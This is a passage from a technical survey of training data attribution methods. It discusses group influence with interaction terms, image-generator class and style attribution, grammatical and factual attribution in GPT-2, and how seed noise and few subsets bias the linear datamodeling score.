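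A large group can help only if its members are mostly mislabelled or mostly correct. Gradient clustering can partly produce such groups, because changing an example's label also changes its gradient. When clustering fails to separate the two kinds, the group score combines a few mislabelled examples with many correct ones, and every member gets the same rank.

### Allowing for overlap between examples

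Adding up scores treats a group of near-duplicates in the same way as a group of unrelated examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term that distinguishes them. Let $\delta$ be the sum of the parameter changes that influence functions predict for the group's members. The effect of removing the group is then approximately

$$\nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_f\,\delta$$

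where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the measured output. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second can be split into one contribution for each pair of examples, which is positive when both move the parameters in ways that have similar effects on the output.

Suppose the output is the loss on a query, with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10 in every relevant direction, and removing any one of forty pages moves the parameters by 0.01. Summing the forty single-page scores gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.4. If the pages all move the parameters in the same direction, the curvature term adds $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 0.4^2 = 0.8$, for a total of 1.2. If they move the parameters in forty perpendicular directions, it adds $40 \times \tfrac12 \times 10 \times 0.01^2 = 0.02$, for a total of 0.42. Two groups with the same summed score can therefore have very different predicted effects.

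This term accounts for the curvature of the output but still uses the Hessian of the full training set, so it corrects a different error from the one in the Newton formula. Koh and colleagues had also noticed the error from ignoring this curvature, and suggested calculating the test loss directly at the predicted parameters. An earlier second-order method by Basu, You and Feizi tried to improve the prediction of the parameters instead. Non-additive datamodels learn interactions from retrained models.

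Heo and colleagues tested their formula on six combinations of dataset and model, with 50 groups for each. Each group contained a random training example and its 399 nearest neighbours, judged by the model's outputs, except that groups from the small dataset on concrete strength had 100 examples. For each group, they retrained the model from scratch without it and measured the change in average test loss. They don't mention repeating this over several seeds.

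All the groups within a dataset were the same size, so group size couldn't help with the ranking. Standard influence functions had a high rank correlation with retraining for handwritten digits, but one close to zero for the harder combinations. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as standard influence functions. The new formula did best on all six combinations, with an improvement of up to 0.67. The correction by Basu and colleagues gave unstable results.

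If two rankings of 50 groups were unrelated, their correlation would usually fall between −0.28 and 0.28, so the largest improvement is very unlikely to be luck. Seed noise in the retrained models can't fully explain the poor results for standard influence functions, because the new formula predicted the same measurements better. In these cases, much of the problem was systematic error from adding up scores.

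But the improvement may depend on the choice of output. Average test loss is often near its lowest point after training, so its slope is small, its curvature matters most, and any large movement of the parameters tends to raise it. The new term might therefore rank groups mainly by how far their removal moves the model, though Heo and colleagues didn't test the term on its own. It might help less with a single question about tides, where the slope could be large.

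They also used the formula to choose training data for the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. From a pool of about 270,000 instructions, they selected 5% for each of seven tasks and averaged the results over five training seeds. Choosing the highest standard scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Allowing for overlap raised the average to 66.9. On school mathematics problems, standard scores gave 19.4, random selection gave 46.8, and allowing for overlap gave 52.7.

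With smaller image classifiers, the images with the highest standard scores came from only a few classes. This supports the explanation that the pruning results were below chance because the selected examples together cover too little of the task, even though each may look useful individually.

### Image classes and art styles

*GUDA* tests whether attribution can identify the group that contributed most to a generated image. In the first experiment, the groups were the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The researchers trained one image generator on all the classes and ten others that each lacked one class. For each of 2,048 generated images, they measured how much removing each class lowered a bound on the image's log-probability.

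The full model skipped a random class in each pass through the data. This kept the amount of training equal, so the comparison measured the effect of removing horses rather than the effect of training on fewer pictures.

To avoid retraining, the proposed method briefly trains the full model to forget a class by redirecting noisy images from that class towards similar images from the remaining classes. Another method, DAS, uses gradients to score individual images, and the researchers averaged its scores within each class. The table shows how often each method's top class matched the one from retraining, and how well each method ranked all ten classes.

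| Method | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting each class | 72.7% | 0.265 |
| Averaged DAS scores | 71.6% | 0.267 |
| Visual similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 0.030 |

Scoring groups directly did not clearly improve on averaging good single-image scores. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is about as large as the sampling error for 2,048 images. Forgetting did take far less computing, however. Visual similarity also did fairly well without using the generator's training. Finding the top class may often be easy, because a generated image of a horse usually depends most on pictures of horses.

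The low rank correlations are hard to interpret because each removal had only one retrained model. If the model without horses happened to be slightly worse than the others, horses would look more important for all 2,048 images. Testing more images would not remove this error. With a noise-to-signal ratio of 12, even a perfect method would have an expected correlation of only about 0.28 with the measured effects. Retraining the eleven models with new seeds would show whether the measurements are that noisy.

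The choice of output adds more uncertainty. The researchers also estimated the log-probabilities more directly, using the same trained models, and the two measures agreed on the most important class for only 68% of images. This calculation used five random seeds, which affected only the log-probability estimate, not the training.

Real groups often have unclear boundaries. When the researchers moved 5% of each class's images into other classes and retrained, agreement on the top class fell from 72.7% to 67.3%. Some of this fall could come from the new training runs rather than the misplaced images.

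In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, on 60 art styles, then repeated the fine-tuning 16 times, leaving out a different style each time. Forgetting styles identified the same top style as retraining for 45.6% of 320 images, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity and about 6% by chance. Its rank correlation was 0.239, again with one retrained model per group. The original generator had probably already seen many of these styles, so the experiment measures only what the fine-tuning images added to the model's knowledge of them.

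### Grammatical patterns and facts

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed sentences from training data to find out which ones a language model needed, then checked whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highly. They trained GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they also trained models on text with the sentences containing that pattern filtered out. The patterns included the agreement of pronouns such as "himself" with the subject and the use of words like "anymore" with a negation.

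The tests measured how often a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, so chance accuracy was 50%. For the largest training set, accuracy after filtering fell from 86% to 54% on words like "anymore" and from 59% to 45% on a pattern in questions, so the removed groups had clearly mattered for these patterns.

The researchers then scored each sentence by subtracting its influence on an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on the correct one, "The boy hurt himself". The removed sentences had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus for most combinations of pattern, method and training size.

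The highest-scoring single sentences were less consistent. At 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top ten contained the target pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". For pronoun agreement, the best figure was only 30%, while a keyword search found sentences with the right pronouns every time. Many of the top-scoring sentences that lacked the target pattern were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee", whose pronoun also matches its subject.

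Group averages were therefore more dependable than lists of individual sentences, but they were tested on an easier task. An average over thousands of sentences can reveal a small difference between one relevant group and everything else. Ranking many groups by the effect of removing them would be harder. Filtering out the "There are few cars" pattern had a large effect only in the models trained on the least data, although the methods found that pattern best in the largest model.

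The results were weaker for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with some sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the training text fell by 3.7 percentage points for a general corpus and 3.2 points for Wikipedia. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences, at most 35% mentioned both parts for the general corpus and at most 26% for Wikipedia.

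The small net falls in accuracy combine larger losses and gains. The model trained on the filtered general corpus got 52 facts wrong that the full model got right, but its accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, or about 22 of the 601 facts. It must therefore have gained about 30 facts that the full model got wrong. The corresponding figures for Wikipedia are 261 lost and about 160 gained. Some gains are easy to explain, since removing mentions of Warsaw also removes a plausible wrong answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

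Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed for each training size, and the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders. They then tested attribution on the facts that only the full model knew, but some of those differences may be seed noise. If the filtered model missed a fact because the order changed, there was no removed sentence for attribution to identify as the cause.

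## Random-subset tests: noise in the linear datamodeling score

Retraining a model once for each site or topic left out takes a lot of compute, so most published tests of attribution methods use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares summed scores with the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. Each subset usually contains half the training set. The LDS therefore tests group scores, but the groups are very large and their members are chosen at random rather than by a shared site or topic.

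### What random halves can test

If effects add up, the LDS has a simple interpretation. Let $t_i$ be the true effect of example $i$ and $s_i$ its score, and draw random subsets that each contain a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ examples. Across subsets, the covariance between the summed scores and the summed effects is

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(t_i-\bar t)$$

Both variances contain the same multiplier, so it cancels, and the correlation across subsets equals the ordinary correlation between scores and effects across single examples. Adding up 25,000 scores doesn't make the attribution look more accurate, for the same reason that sorting documents into random groups doesn't make their scores more reliable.

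A high correlation across the whole dataset is weak evidence that the score for any one example is accurate. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images have effects with a standard deviation of 10, and the effects of the rest have a standard deviation of 0.5. A method that scored the 500 perfectly and gave every other image zero would reach a correlation of 0.90, though it would provide no information about 99% of the images. Park and colleagues did something similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs. They kept only 1,000 nonzero TRAK scores for each query, and TRAK still had a higher LDS than TracIn, influence functions or datamodels built from 30,000 networks.

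Random halves also provide little information about coherent sources, because they almost never leave out a whole source. A random half of the million-document corpus would contain about 1,500 of a site's 3,000 pages, and 95% of halves would contain between about 1,445 and 1,555. The LDS therefore depends on how these small fluctuations affect the model, not on how removing the site would affect it. A random half would omit all forty duplicate pages about tides with a probability of about one in a trillion. Every model in the test would be trained on several copies of the explanation, so the LDS could not show that the model loses the answer when the whole cluster is removed. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that very different relationships between subsets and outputs can produce the same individual scores, and so the same summed predictions.

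Methods can also rank differently on the LDS than on a test that removes the examples they score highest. In 2024, Bae and colleagues introduced SOURCE, which divides a training run into a few stages and uses saved checkpoints to estimate how an example's effect carries through later stages. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, the researchers then removed the training images that each method ranked highest and retrained with three seeds to see whether the model misclassified the test image. SOURCE did best on this test, even on CIFAR-10. The results may differ because the removal test depends only on the largest positive scores, whereas the LDS also depends on the negative ones.

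### Removing one example instead of half

When Bae and colleagues varied how much data the subsets left out, the LDS dropped sharply for every method once only one example was missing. They blamed seed noise in the retrained models. Gradient-based methods should be most accurate when very little data is missing, because they extrapolate from a model trained on all of it.

Tests with a fixed seed support this explanation. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed between 1% and 20% of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was close to 1 for the smallest removals and fell as they removed more, as one would expect from a linear approximation without noise. The comparison is imperfect because MAGIC calculates exact derivatives and 1% of a dataset is still many examples.

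Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) found another sign of noise using *dattri*, an open-source library for comparing attribution methods. They trained models on 5,000 handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and trained others on random halves of the data. With logistic regression, where retraining reaches nearly the same solution every time, every method did better than chance on both tests. With a small neural network, no method predicted the effects of single images well, but several still predicted the outputs for random halves. Correlations may have been lower overall for the network because influence functions suit logistic regression better, but that doesn't explain why the same attribution scores for the same network predicted results for halves and not for single images. If the effects of single images add up, the two correlations should be about equal without noise.

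### How seed noise lowers the LDS

Vary and colleagues worked out how much seed noise lowers the measured correlation. After $R$ training runs on subset $S$, the average output is

$$\bar f_R(S) = F(S) + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon_r$$

where $F(S)$ is the expected output for that subset and $\varepsilon_r$ is the noise in run $r$. Let $G(S)$ be the sum of the attribution scores in the subset. If the retrained models and the attribution use different seeds, the noise is unrelated to $G$, so it doesn't change the covariance between scores and outputs. It does raise the variance of the outputs, from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so the result is

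$$\mathrm{Corr}(G,\bar f_R) = \frac{\mathrm{Corr}(G,F)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Using more subsets doesn't reduce it, so with five seeds per subset, the value would be too low even with an unlimited number of subsets.

To measure $\lambda$, Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, with 300 halves and 40 seeds per half. They also fine-tuned BERT 8,000 times on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 8,000 times on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the median noise-to-signal ratio across queries and the factor by which noise multiplies the true correlation, according to the formula.

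| Dataset | Noise-to-signal ratio | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With one model trained per subset, a perfect attribution method would have a correlation of only about 0.48 on CIFAR-10. Noise matters much less for the two language tasks, probably in large part because BERT and GPT-2 always started from the same pre-trained parameters, while the image classifiers started from random ones. Noise may therefore matter more for language models trained from scratch.

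These factors can adjust published results. Park and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.271 for TRAK on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI, with five models per subset. Vary and colleagues followed the same training setups, so their factors should roughly apply. Without seed noise, the scores would be about 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on QNLI. About half of the gap between the two datasets seems to come from noisier retraining on CIFAR-10 rather than from worse attribution.

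Seed noise lowers every method's correlation by about the same factor, so it shouldn't usually change which method comes first on one set of retrained models. But it can mislead people who compare scores across datasets, removal sizes or studies with different numbers of seeds. Park and colleagues saw lower scores when they tested TRAK with a single model per subset, and attributed them to noise. Bae and colleagues found that the LDS rose with more seeds and used as many as their compute allowed, from five for the language tasks to 100 for small tabular datasets. Scores from tests with a fixed seed, such as those Lee and colleagues ran by dropping random blocks of text, aren't directly comparable with scores averaged over seeds.

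### Noise at different removal sizes

The same formula explains the drop for single examples. If subsets leave out $k$ of the $n$ training examples and effects add up, the variance due to the data is about

$$\sigma_F^2 \approx \frac{k(n-k)}{n}\,\sigma_t^2$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the effects of single examples. For 50,000 images, this is $12{,}500\,\sigma_t^2$ when half are missing, but only $\sigma_t^2$ when one is missing. Retraining noise stays roughly the same. Starting from the measured ratio of 3.43 for random halves, the formula gives these values:

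| Images removed | Noise-to-signal ratio | Factor with 5 seeds | Factor with 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 3.43 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 9.5 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 87 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 860 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 43,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With 20 seeds, the LDS would fall only slightly when subsets leave out a tenth of the data instead of half, but it would collapse when they leave out one image. This matches the pattern Bae and colleagues found, although they tested several datasets and the table covers only one. The calculation assumes that an image has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. An image probably matters less when nearly all the others are present, so the true ratio for a single image could be higher.

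Small datasets should be less noisy in this respect, because each example is a larger share of the data. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that randomly samples parameters near their trained values and measures how the losses on different examples vary together. They found that the LDS of every method rose when they trained on smaller parts of CIFAR-10, which is consistent with each image having a larger effect, though the attribution may also have become more accurate.

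These ratios don't apply to whole sites, because removing pages with similar effects changes a model more than removing the same number of random pages.

### Correcting for seed noise

With at least two seeds per subset, a tester can estimate the noise and remove its effect on the correlation. The procedure of Vary and colleagues has four steps:

1. For each subset, calculate the variance of the outputs across seeds.
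2. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
3. Calculate the variance of the subsets' average outputs, and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ to estimate $\sigma_F^2$.
4. Use this smaller variance to calculate the correlation with the summed scores.

Suppose a tester trains two models per subset. The subset averages have a variance of 2.7, and the variance across seeds is 3.4. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 1.7, so the signal variance is $2.7-1.7=1.0$. If the measured correlation is 0.30, the corrected value is $0.30\times\sqrt{2.7/1.0}$, or 0.49.

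The correction also makes better use of a limited number of training runs. Without it, using more seeds per subset reduces the bias but leaves fewer subsets to correlate. Vary and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that, without the correction, shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs under the best balance of seeds and subsets. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds per subset, the bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of eight. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from two seeds per subset had much less bias than the uncorrected score from 20.

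Researchers comparing a new method with published results may want the lower, uncorrected score, because that is what earlier papers report. Vary and colleagues estimate the score that five seeds would have given by dividing the corrected correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$. Doing this from two seeds took two to five times fewer training runs than training five models per subset. Some of this saving comes from using two runs per subset instead of five, which would save a factor of 2.5 with the same number of subsets.

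The formula applies to ordinary correlations, whereas the LDS is a rank correlation. Converting between them assumes that the summed scores and the outputs follow a joint bell curve. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds or models, the average error from this assumption was below 0.006. The fit was worst for WikiText-2, where averaging more seeds moved the outputs further from a bell curve. Sums over thousands of random examples tend towards a bell curve, but the effects of removing whole sites might not, so the conversion could be less accurate for coherent groups.

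This correction can't fix tests that remove one example. If noise makes up nearly all the measured variance, subtracting an imperfect estimate of it can leave a value that is far too large, far too small or negative. To prevent this, Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the measured variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation. In a test that removes one image from 50,000 and uses two seeds, the signal would be only about 0.005% of the measured variance, far below that minimum.

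### Bias from using few subsets

A small number of subsets also makes the LDS too low on average, even without seed noise. If $\rho$ is the true rank correlation, the expected result from $m$ subsets is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho] = \rho + \frac{3(\tau-\rho)}{m+1}$$

Here $\tau$ is Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings. It is the proportion of pairs of subsets that the scores put in the right order, minus the proportion they put in the wrong order. Tau is usually closer to zero than $\rho$. For weak correlations between normally distributed quantities, it is about two-thirds of $\rho$, so the LDS is too low by a fraction of about $1/(m+1)$, which is 20% with four subsets, 3% with 32 and 1% with 100.

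Solving the equation for $\rho$ gives an estimate without this bias:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(m+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{m-2}$$

In the earlier example with documents A to D, the LDS over four subsets was 0.8. The scores ordered five of the six pairs correctly, so tau was 0.67 and the corrected LDS is 1, which is too high for a ranking with a mistake in it. The corrected estimate is right only on average, and a single estimate from four subsets is very noisy. But researchers usually average the LDS over many queries, which reduces random errors but not bias, so the correction is still worthwhile.

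On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 queries, the corrected estimate from four subsets had a typical error of 3.2% relative to the score from all 300. With 32 subsets, it was as accurate as the ordinary LDS with 96. These savings are smaller than they look, because Vary and colleagues averaged each subset's output over 40 seeds, so four subsets took 160 training runs. Vary and colleagues found similar gains with five seeds per subset on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

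In a typical CIFAR-10 test with 100 subsets and five seeds, the bias from using few subsets is only about 1%, while seed noise lowers the correlation by 23%, so correcting for seed noise matters far more. On QNLI, where five seeds leave an error of only about 2%, the two biases are similar in size.

### Noise in the attribution scores

The attribution scores have noise of their own, which affects the LDS in a similar way. Let $c$ be the noise-to-signal ratio of the summed scores across subsets. If $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation that an attribution ensemble of unlimited size would reach, an ensemble of $E$ models has an expected correlation of about

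$$\rho_E \approx \frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/E}}$$

A tester can estimate $c$ from a few models. Subtracting one model's summed scores from another's removes the signal they share and leaves only noise, with twice the variance of the noise in one model. The tester can then forecast the correlation for a larger ensemble from $K$ models:

$$\rho_E \approx \rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

For example, if $c$ is 8 and two models reach a correlation of 0.20, the forecast for 20 models is 0.38. Vary and colleagues compared such forecasts with measured results, using ensembles of up to 30 models for influence functions on CIFAR-10. Forecasts from two models were usually within 0.008 of the measured LDS. Single-model TRAK scores on CIFAR-10 were so noisy that the forecast needed five models.

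Noise in the retrained models lowers the measured LDS without changing the accuracy of the attribution scores, while noise in the attribution makes the scores less accurate. The next table shows the difference for $\rho_\infty = 0.60$, $c = 8$ and the CIFAR-10 retraining noise.

| Models in the attribution ensemble | True correlation | Measured with 5 seeds per subset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
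| 5 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.46 |

In the first row, correcting for retraining noise raises 0.15 to 0.20, which is the right figure for an engineer who will use scores from one model. Reporting 0.60 would be misleading, because the engineer doesn't have the scores that figure describes. To get closer to 0.60, the engineer would have to train more models and average their scores. Bae and colleagues saw large improvements for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE when they averaged over ten models. On the larger networks that Deng, Li and colleagues tested, only TRAK with an ensemble did clearly better than chance.

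Summing scores over random halves, like summing them over random groups, does not change their noise-to-signal ratio. A $c$ of 8 therefore means that single-example scores from two models have an expected correlation of $1/(1+8)$, or about 0.11.

Even without noise in the predicted or measured outputs, the LDS compares only average outputs, so it doesn't measure how well a method predicts the changes in spread that Mlodozeniec and colleagues study.

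### Small error bars around a biased score

Published LDS results often have narrow error bars. Park and colleagues' 95% interval for TRAK on CIFAR-10 was 0.271 ± 0.004, far below the estimate of 0.35 without seed noise. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the results to see how much the average changes. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), which compares approximations for influence functions, states that its bootstrap intervals account for the random choice of subsets. These intervals show how precisely the test measures its average, but not how far that average is from the correlation without noise.

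Deng, Li and colleagues examined uncertainty more directly, using a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for photographs of cats and dogs. They trained the models used for attribution with five different seeds and tested all five on the same subsets. Then they kept the attribution models fixed and drew five independent sets of subsets. The error bars were small in both tests, except for methods with an LDS near zero.

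The bars show the standard error of the mean, so individual results varied about 2.2 times as much. More importantly, the library's standard test uses 50 random halves and trains only one model on each. Deng, Li and colleagues didn't estimate the noise-to-signal ratio. If it were 3.43, as on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, all five sets of subsets would give closely matching correlations, each about half the true value.

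Repeating the whole experiment has the same limitation. Kreer and colleagues repeated their attribution and retraining five times with new seeds, so their error bars include more sources of variation than a bootstrap over subsets, which helps in judging whether one method really beats another. But seed noise lowers the expected correlation by the same amount in every repetition, so the spread between repetitions doesn't measure that loss.

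A stable LDS doesn't imply stable attribution scores either. In the example with a $c$ of 8, scores from two training runs would each have a true correlation of about 0.20 with the outputs, and averaging over hundreds of queries could make that figure very repeatable. But the two sets of scores would correlate with each other at only 0.11. The top-ranked documents for a single query could be mostly different in each run, even though the method's LDS hardly changed.

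## Linear datamodeling scores computed on groups

A tester can also build subsets from whole groups, so that each site or topic is either entirely in the training data or left out. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) then compares sums of group scores with the outputs of the retrained models. This comes closer to testing what a site contributes. However, with only a handful of groups, the tester has little to generalise from, and the effects of whole groups are less likely to be additive.

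### Fewer and larger units

A linear datamodel for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 coefficients, one per training image. If the images are divided into eight groups, the model has only eight coefficients plus a constant, so a few dozen training runs may be enough to fit it.

The effects of coherent groups are also easier to distinguish from seed noise. If effects are additive and the true effects of a group's $m$ members have correlation $r_t$, choosing random halves by group makes the variance between them $1+(m-1)r_t$ times as large as choosing them by single example. The noise in each training run stays the same. For groups of 100 with $r_t = 0.10$, the multiplier is 10.9, which would lower the CIFAR-10 noise-to-signal ratio from 3.43 to 0.31. With one model trained per subset, noise would then reduce the measured correlation by 13% instead of 52%. Random groups have $r_t = 0$, so they bring no improvement.

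Having few groups also limits the number of distinct subsets. There are 70 ways to choose four groups out of eight and 220 ways to choose three out of twelve, so a tester can train a model on every subset. Doing so removes sampling error and the bias from using few subsets. Each model's output still contains seed noise, which lowers the correlation as it does for random halves.

The 70 subsets don't give 70 independent checks of a method, though, because if group effects are additive, the Pearson correlation across all 70 equals the correlation between the eight group scores and the eight true effects. A method that assigned scores at random would get correlations with a standard deviation of 0.38 for eight groups and 0.30 for twelve. Extra seeds can't reduce this spread, but more groups would, as would queries that depend on different groups.

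### Redundant and complementary sources

Suppose sites A and B both explain the tides, and a model answers correctly if it has seen either one. The sites are redundant. If A instead covers the Moon's gravity and B covers the Earth's rotation, and the model needs both to answer, the sites are complementary. The table compares the fall in accuracy after removing one or both sites with the sum of their leave-one-out scores.

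| Sites removed | Redundant, actual | Redundant, summed | Complementary, actual | Complementary, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No other pair of scores would work for the redundant sites, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1.

Averaging over different subsets doesn't solve this problem. If B is in the training data with probability $t$, then adding A raises accuracy by $1-t$ on average. The leave-one-out effect is the value at $t=1$, which is 0, while random halves ($t=0.5$) give 0.5. The Shapley value averages a group's contribution over every order in which the groups could be added. This is the same as averaging $1-t$ over all $t$, which also gives 0.5. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* shows that these scores can all be computed from the same curve for any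 number of groups.

A could have a score of 0.5 in every training run, but that score would still be an incorrect estimate of the effect of removing only A.

The share of groups in each subset therefore affects the scores. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) calculated that if each group is included with probability $p$, a group's coefficient in a linear datamodel differs from its effect in the full dataset by roughly $(1-p)$ times its total interaction with the other groups. For the two redundant sites, the coefficient is 0.5 when subsets include half the groups and 0.1 when they include 90%.

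The LDS can be undefined even when every score is exact. *Tensor Network Datamodels* gives an example with four groups, which could be two sites about gravity and two about rotation, where the model needs at least one of each. Each site has a Shapley value of 0.25, so every pair has a predicted total of 0.5, but only the four of the six pairs that cover both topics work. The LDS is undefined because all the predictions are the same, whereas a method that predicted each pair's outcome directly could be perfect.

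### One score per group or one prediction per subset

The comparison of these two approaches uses chains of additions, such as 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 7 = 13, 13 + 3 = 16. When a total passes 30, it wraps round to 0. Each training group covers some of the additions, and two interchangeable groups cover each of the three additions in a chain. The training examples show the additions separately, so a model has to combine them in the test.

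For every subset of groups, the researchers trained a separate eight-layer transformer from scratch and measured the log-probability of the correct final answer, averaged over 31 starting numbers. Models with the same seed started from the same parameters. If no group in the subset taught a required addition, the software made the model treat that addition as adding zero, which gives a wrong answer.

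They then fitted several datamodels to some of the subsets and tested them on others:

- The linear model adds up one coefficient per group.
- The cubic model adds terms for combinations of two or three groups.
- The RBF model gives the most weight to observed subsets that differ from the new one by the fewest groups.
- The tensor train has two small matrices for each group, one for when it is included and one for when it is missing, and predicts an outcome by multiplying the matrices in order.

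The tensor train can represent interactions among many groups with few parameters. For each fitted model, the researchers correlated the measured outcomes with the model's direct predictions. They then calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS) by correlating the same outcomes with the sums of its groups' Shapley values.

| Datamodel | Eight groups, LDS | Eight groups, direct | Twelve groups, LDS | Twelve groups, direct |
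|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Cubic | 0.381 | 0.735 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| RBF | 0.386 | 0.738 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Tensor train | 0.358 | 0.697 | 0.031 | 0.164 |

With eight groups, reducing a nonlinear model to one score per group cut its correlation roughly in half. The researchers trained models on all 256 subsets of the groups, fitted the datamodels to 128 of the results, and tested them on the remaining subsets that contained four groups, which would be about 35 of the 70 such subsets. They repeated the fitting and testing 20 times with different observed subsets but used only one training seed. The standard deviations, about 0.02 to 0.06 for these four datamodels, therefore measure variation due to the choice of observed subsets, not the training seed.

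The task design explains these figures quite well. Six of the eight groups matter for each chain, and 28 of the 70 subsets teach all three additions. A predictor that identified exactly those 28 would have an expected rank correlation of about 0.72 if the order within the successful and unsuccessful subsets were random. Exact Shapley values would be equal for the six useful groups and zero for the other two, and their sums would have a correlation of only about 0.40. The RBF model is close to both limits. Its group scores are probably about as good as they could be, and the remaining error comes from adding them up.

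The twelve-group result is harder to interpret. The datamodels were fitted without any of the 220 subsets of size three, then tested on all of them with two training seeds. The tensor train's direct predictions had a correlation of 0.164, compared with 0.031 for its summed scores. But only eight of the 220 subsets teach all three additions. By the same calculation, a predictor that identified exactly those eight would have a correlation of about 0.11, and exact Shapley values about 0.10. The tensor train's advantage must therefore come partly from how it ordered the unsuccessful subsets, which is less interesting than finding the successful ones.

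A separate test measured whether the datamodels could find complete sets of three groups from the interactions they predicted. The tensor train's average precision was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the cubic model (1 is perfect, and chance is about 0.04). This is better evidence that the tensor train learned the structure of the task. However, it had an advantage because it could use any of several orderings of the groups, including some that put interchangeable suppliers next to each other. Someone scoring 12 real websites wouldn't usually know which were interchangeable.

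### A stable score that predicts badly

A version with 24 groups produced scores that were stable but wrong. There are about 16.8 million possible subsets, so the researchers sampled them at random, using three seeds. Each chain needed two optional additions, and three groups taught each addition.

With 1,024 observed subsets, the linear model's squared error was 67% of the variance in the outcomes, compared with 7% for the tensor train. The linear model's error ranged only from 66.9% to 67.0% across the three seeds, and doubling the number of subsets from 512 had reduced it by only about two percentage points, so neither seed noise nor a shortage of subsets can explain an error this large.

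The linear model also did badly at predicting the effect of removing one group from the full set. Removing one group here has no real effect, because two others teach the same addition and the software had already deleted duplicate examples. The linear model's typical error was 1.18 units of log-probability, equivalent to a threefold change in the probability of the correct answer. A model that used only the number of groups present had an error of 0.56, so using the identity of the missing group made the linear model's predictions worse.

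When the researchers removed all three groups that taught one addition, the typical error was 2.74 for the linear model and 1.40 for the tensor train. Even the best method did not predict the effects of these removals accurately.

### How common are strong interactions?

The researchers designed these tasks around interchangeable and complementary groups, so additive scores were arguably bound to fail on them. The researchers acknowledge this and also tested more standard kinds of training.

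In the first test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on documents about five sport–music associations, divided into ten optional groups. They trained on 88 subsets with one seed and split the subsets into fitting and test sets in 15 ways. A linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the outcomes of unseen subsets, and a tensor model explained 67%. Some of the unexplained variance could be seed noise.

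The difference was smaller for AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, another language model, on all 256 subsets of eight groups, using six adapter sizes and three seeds, or 4,608 runs in total. With 128 subsets observed, the linear model estimated the true Shapley values with a median relative error of 0.36, compared with 0.33 for the tensor train and 0.12 for KernelSHAP, a method designed to estimate Shapley values. Across different numbers of observed subsets, RBF and polynomial models did better overall than the tensor models.

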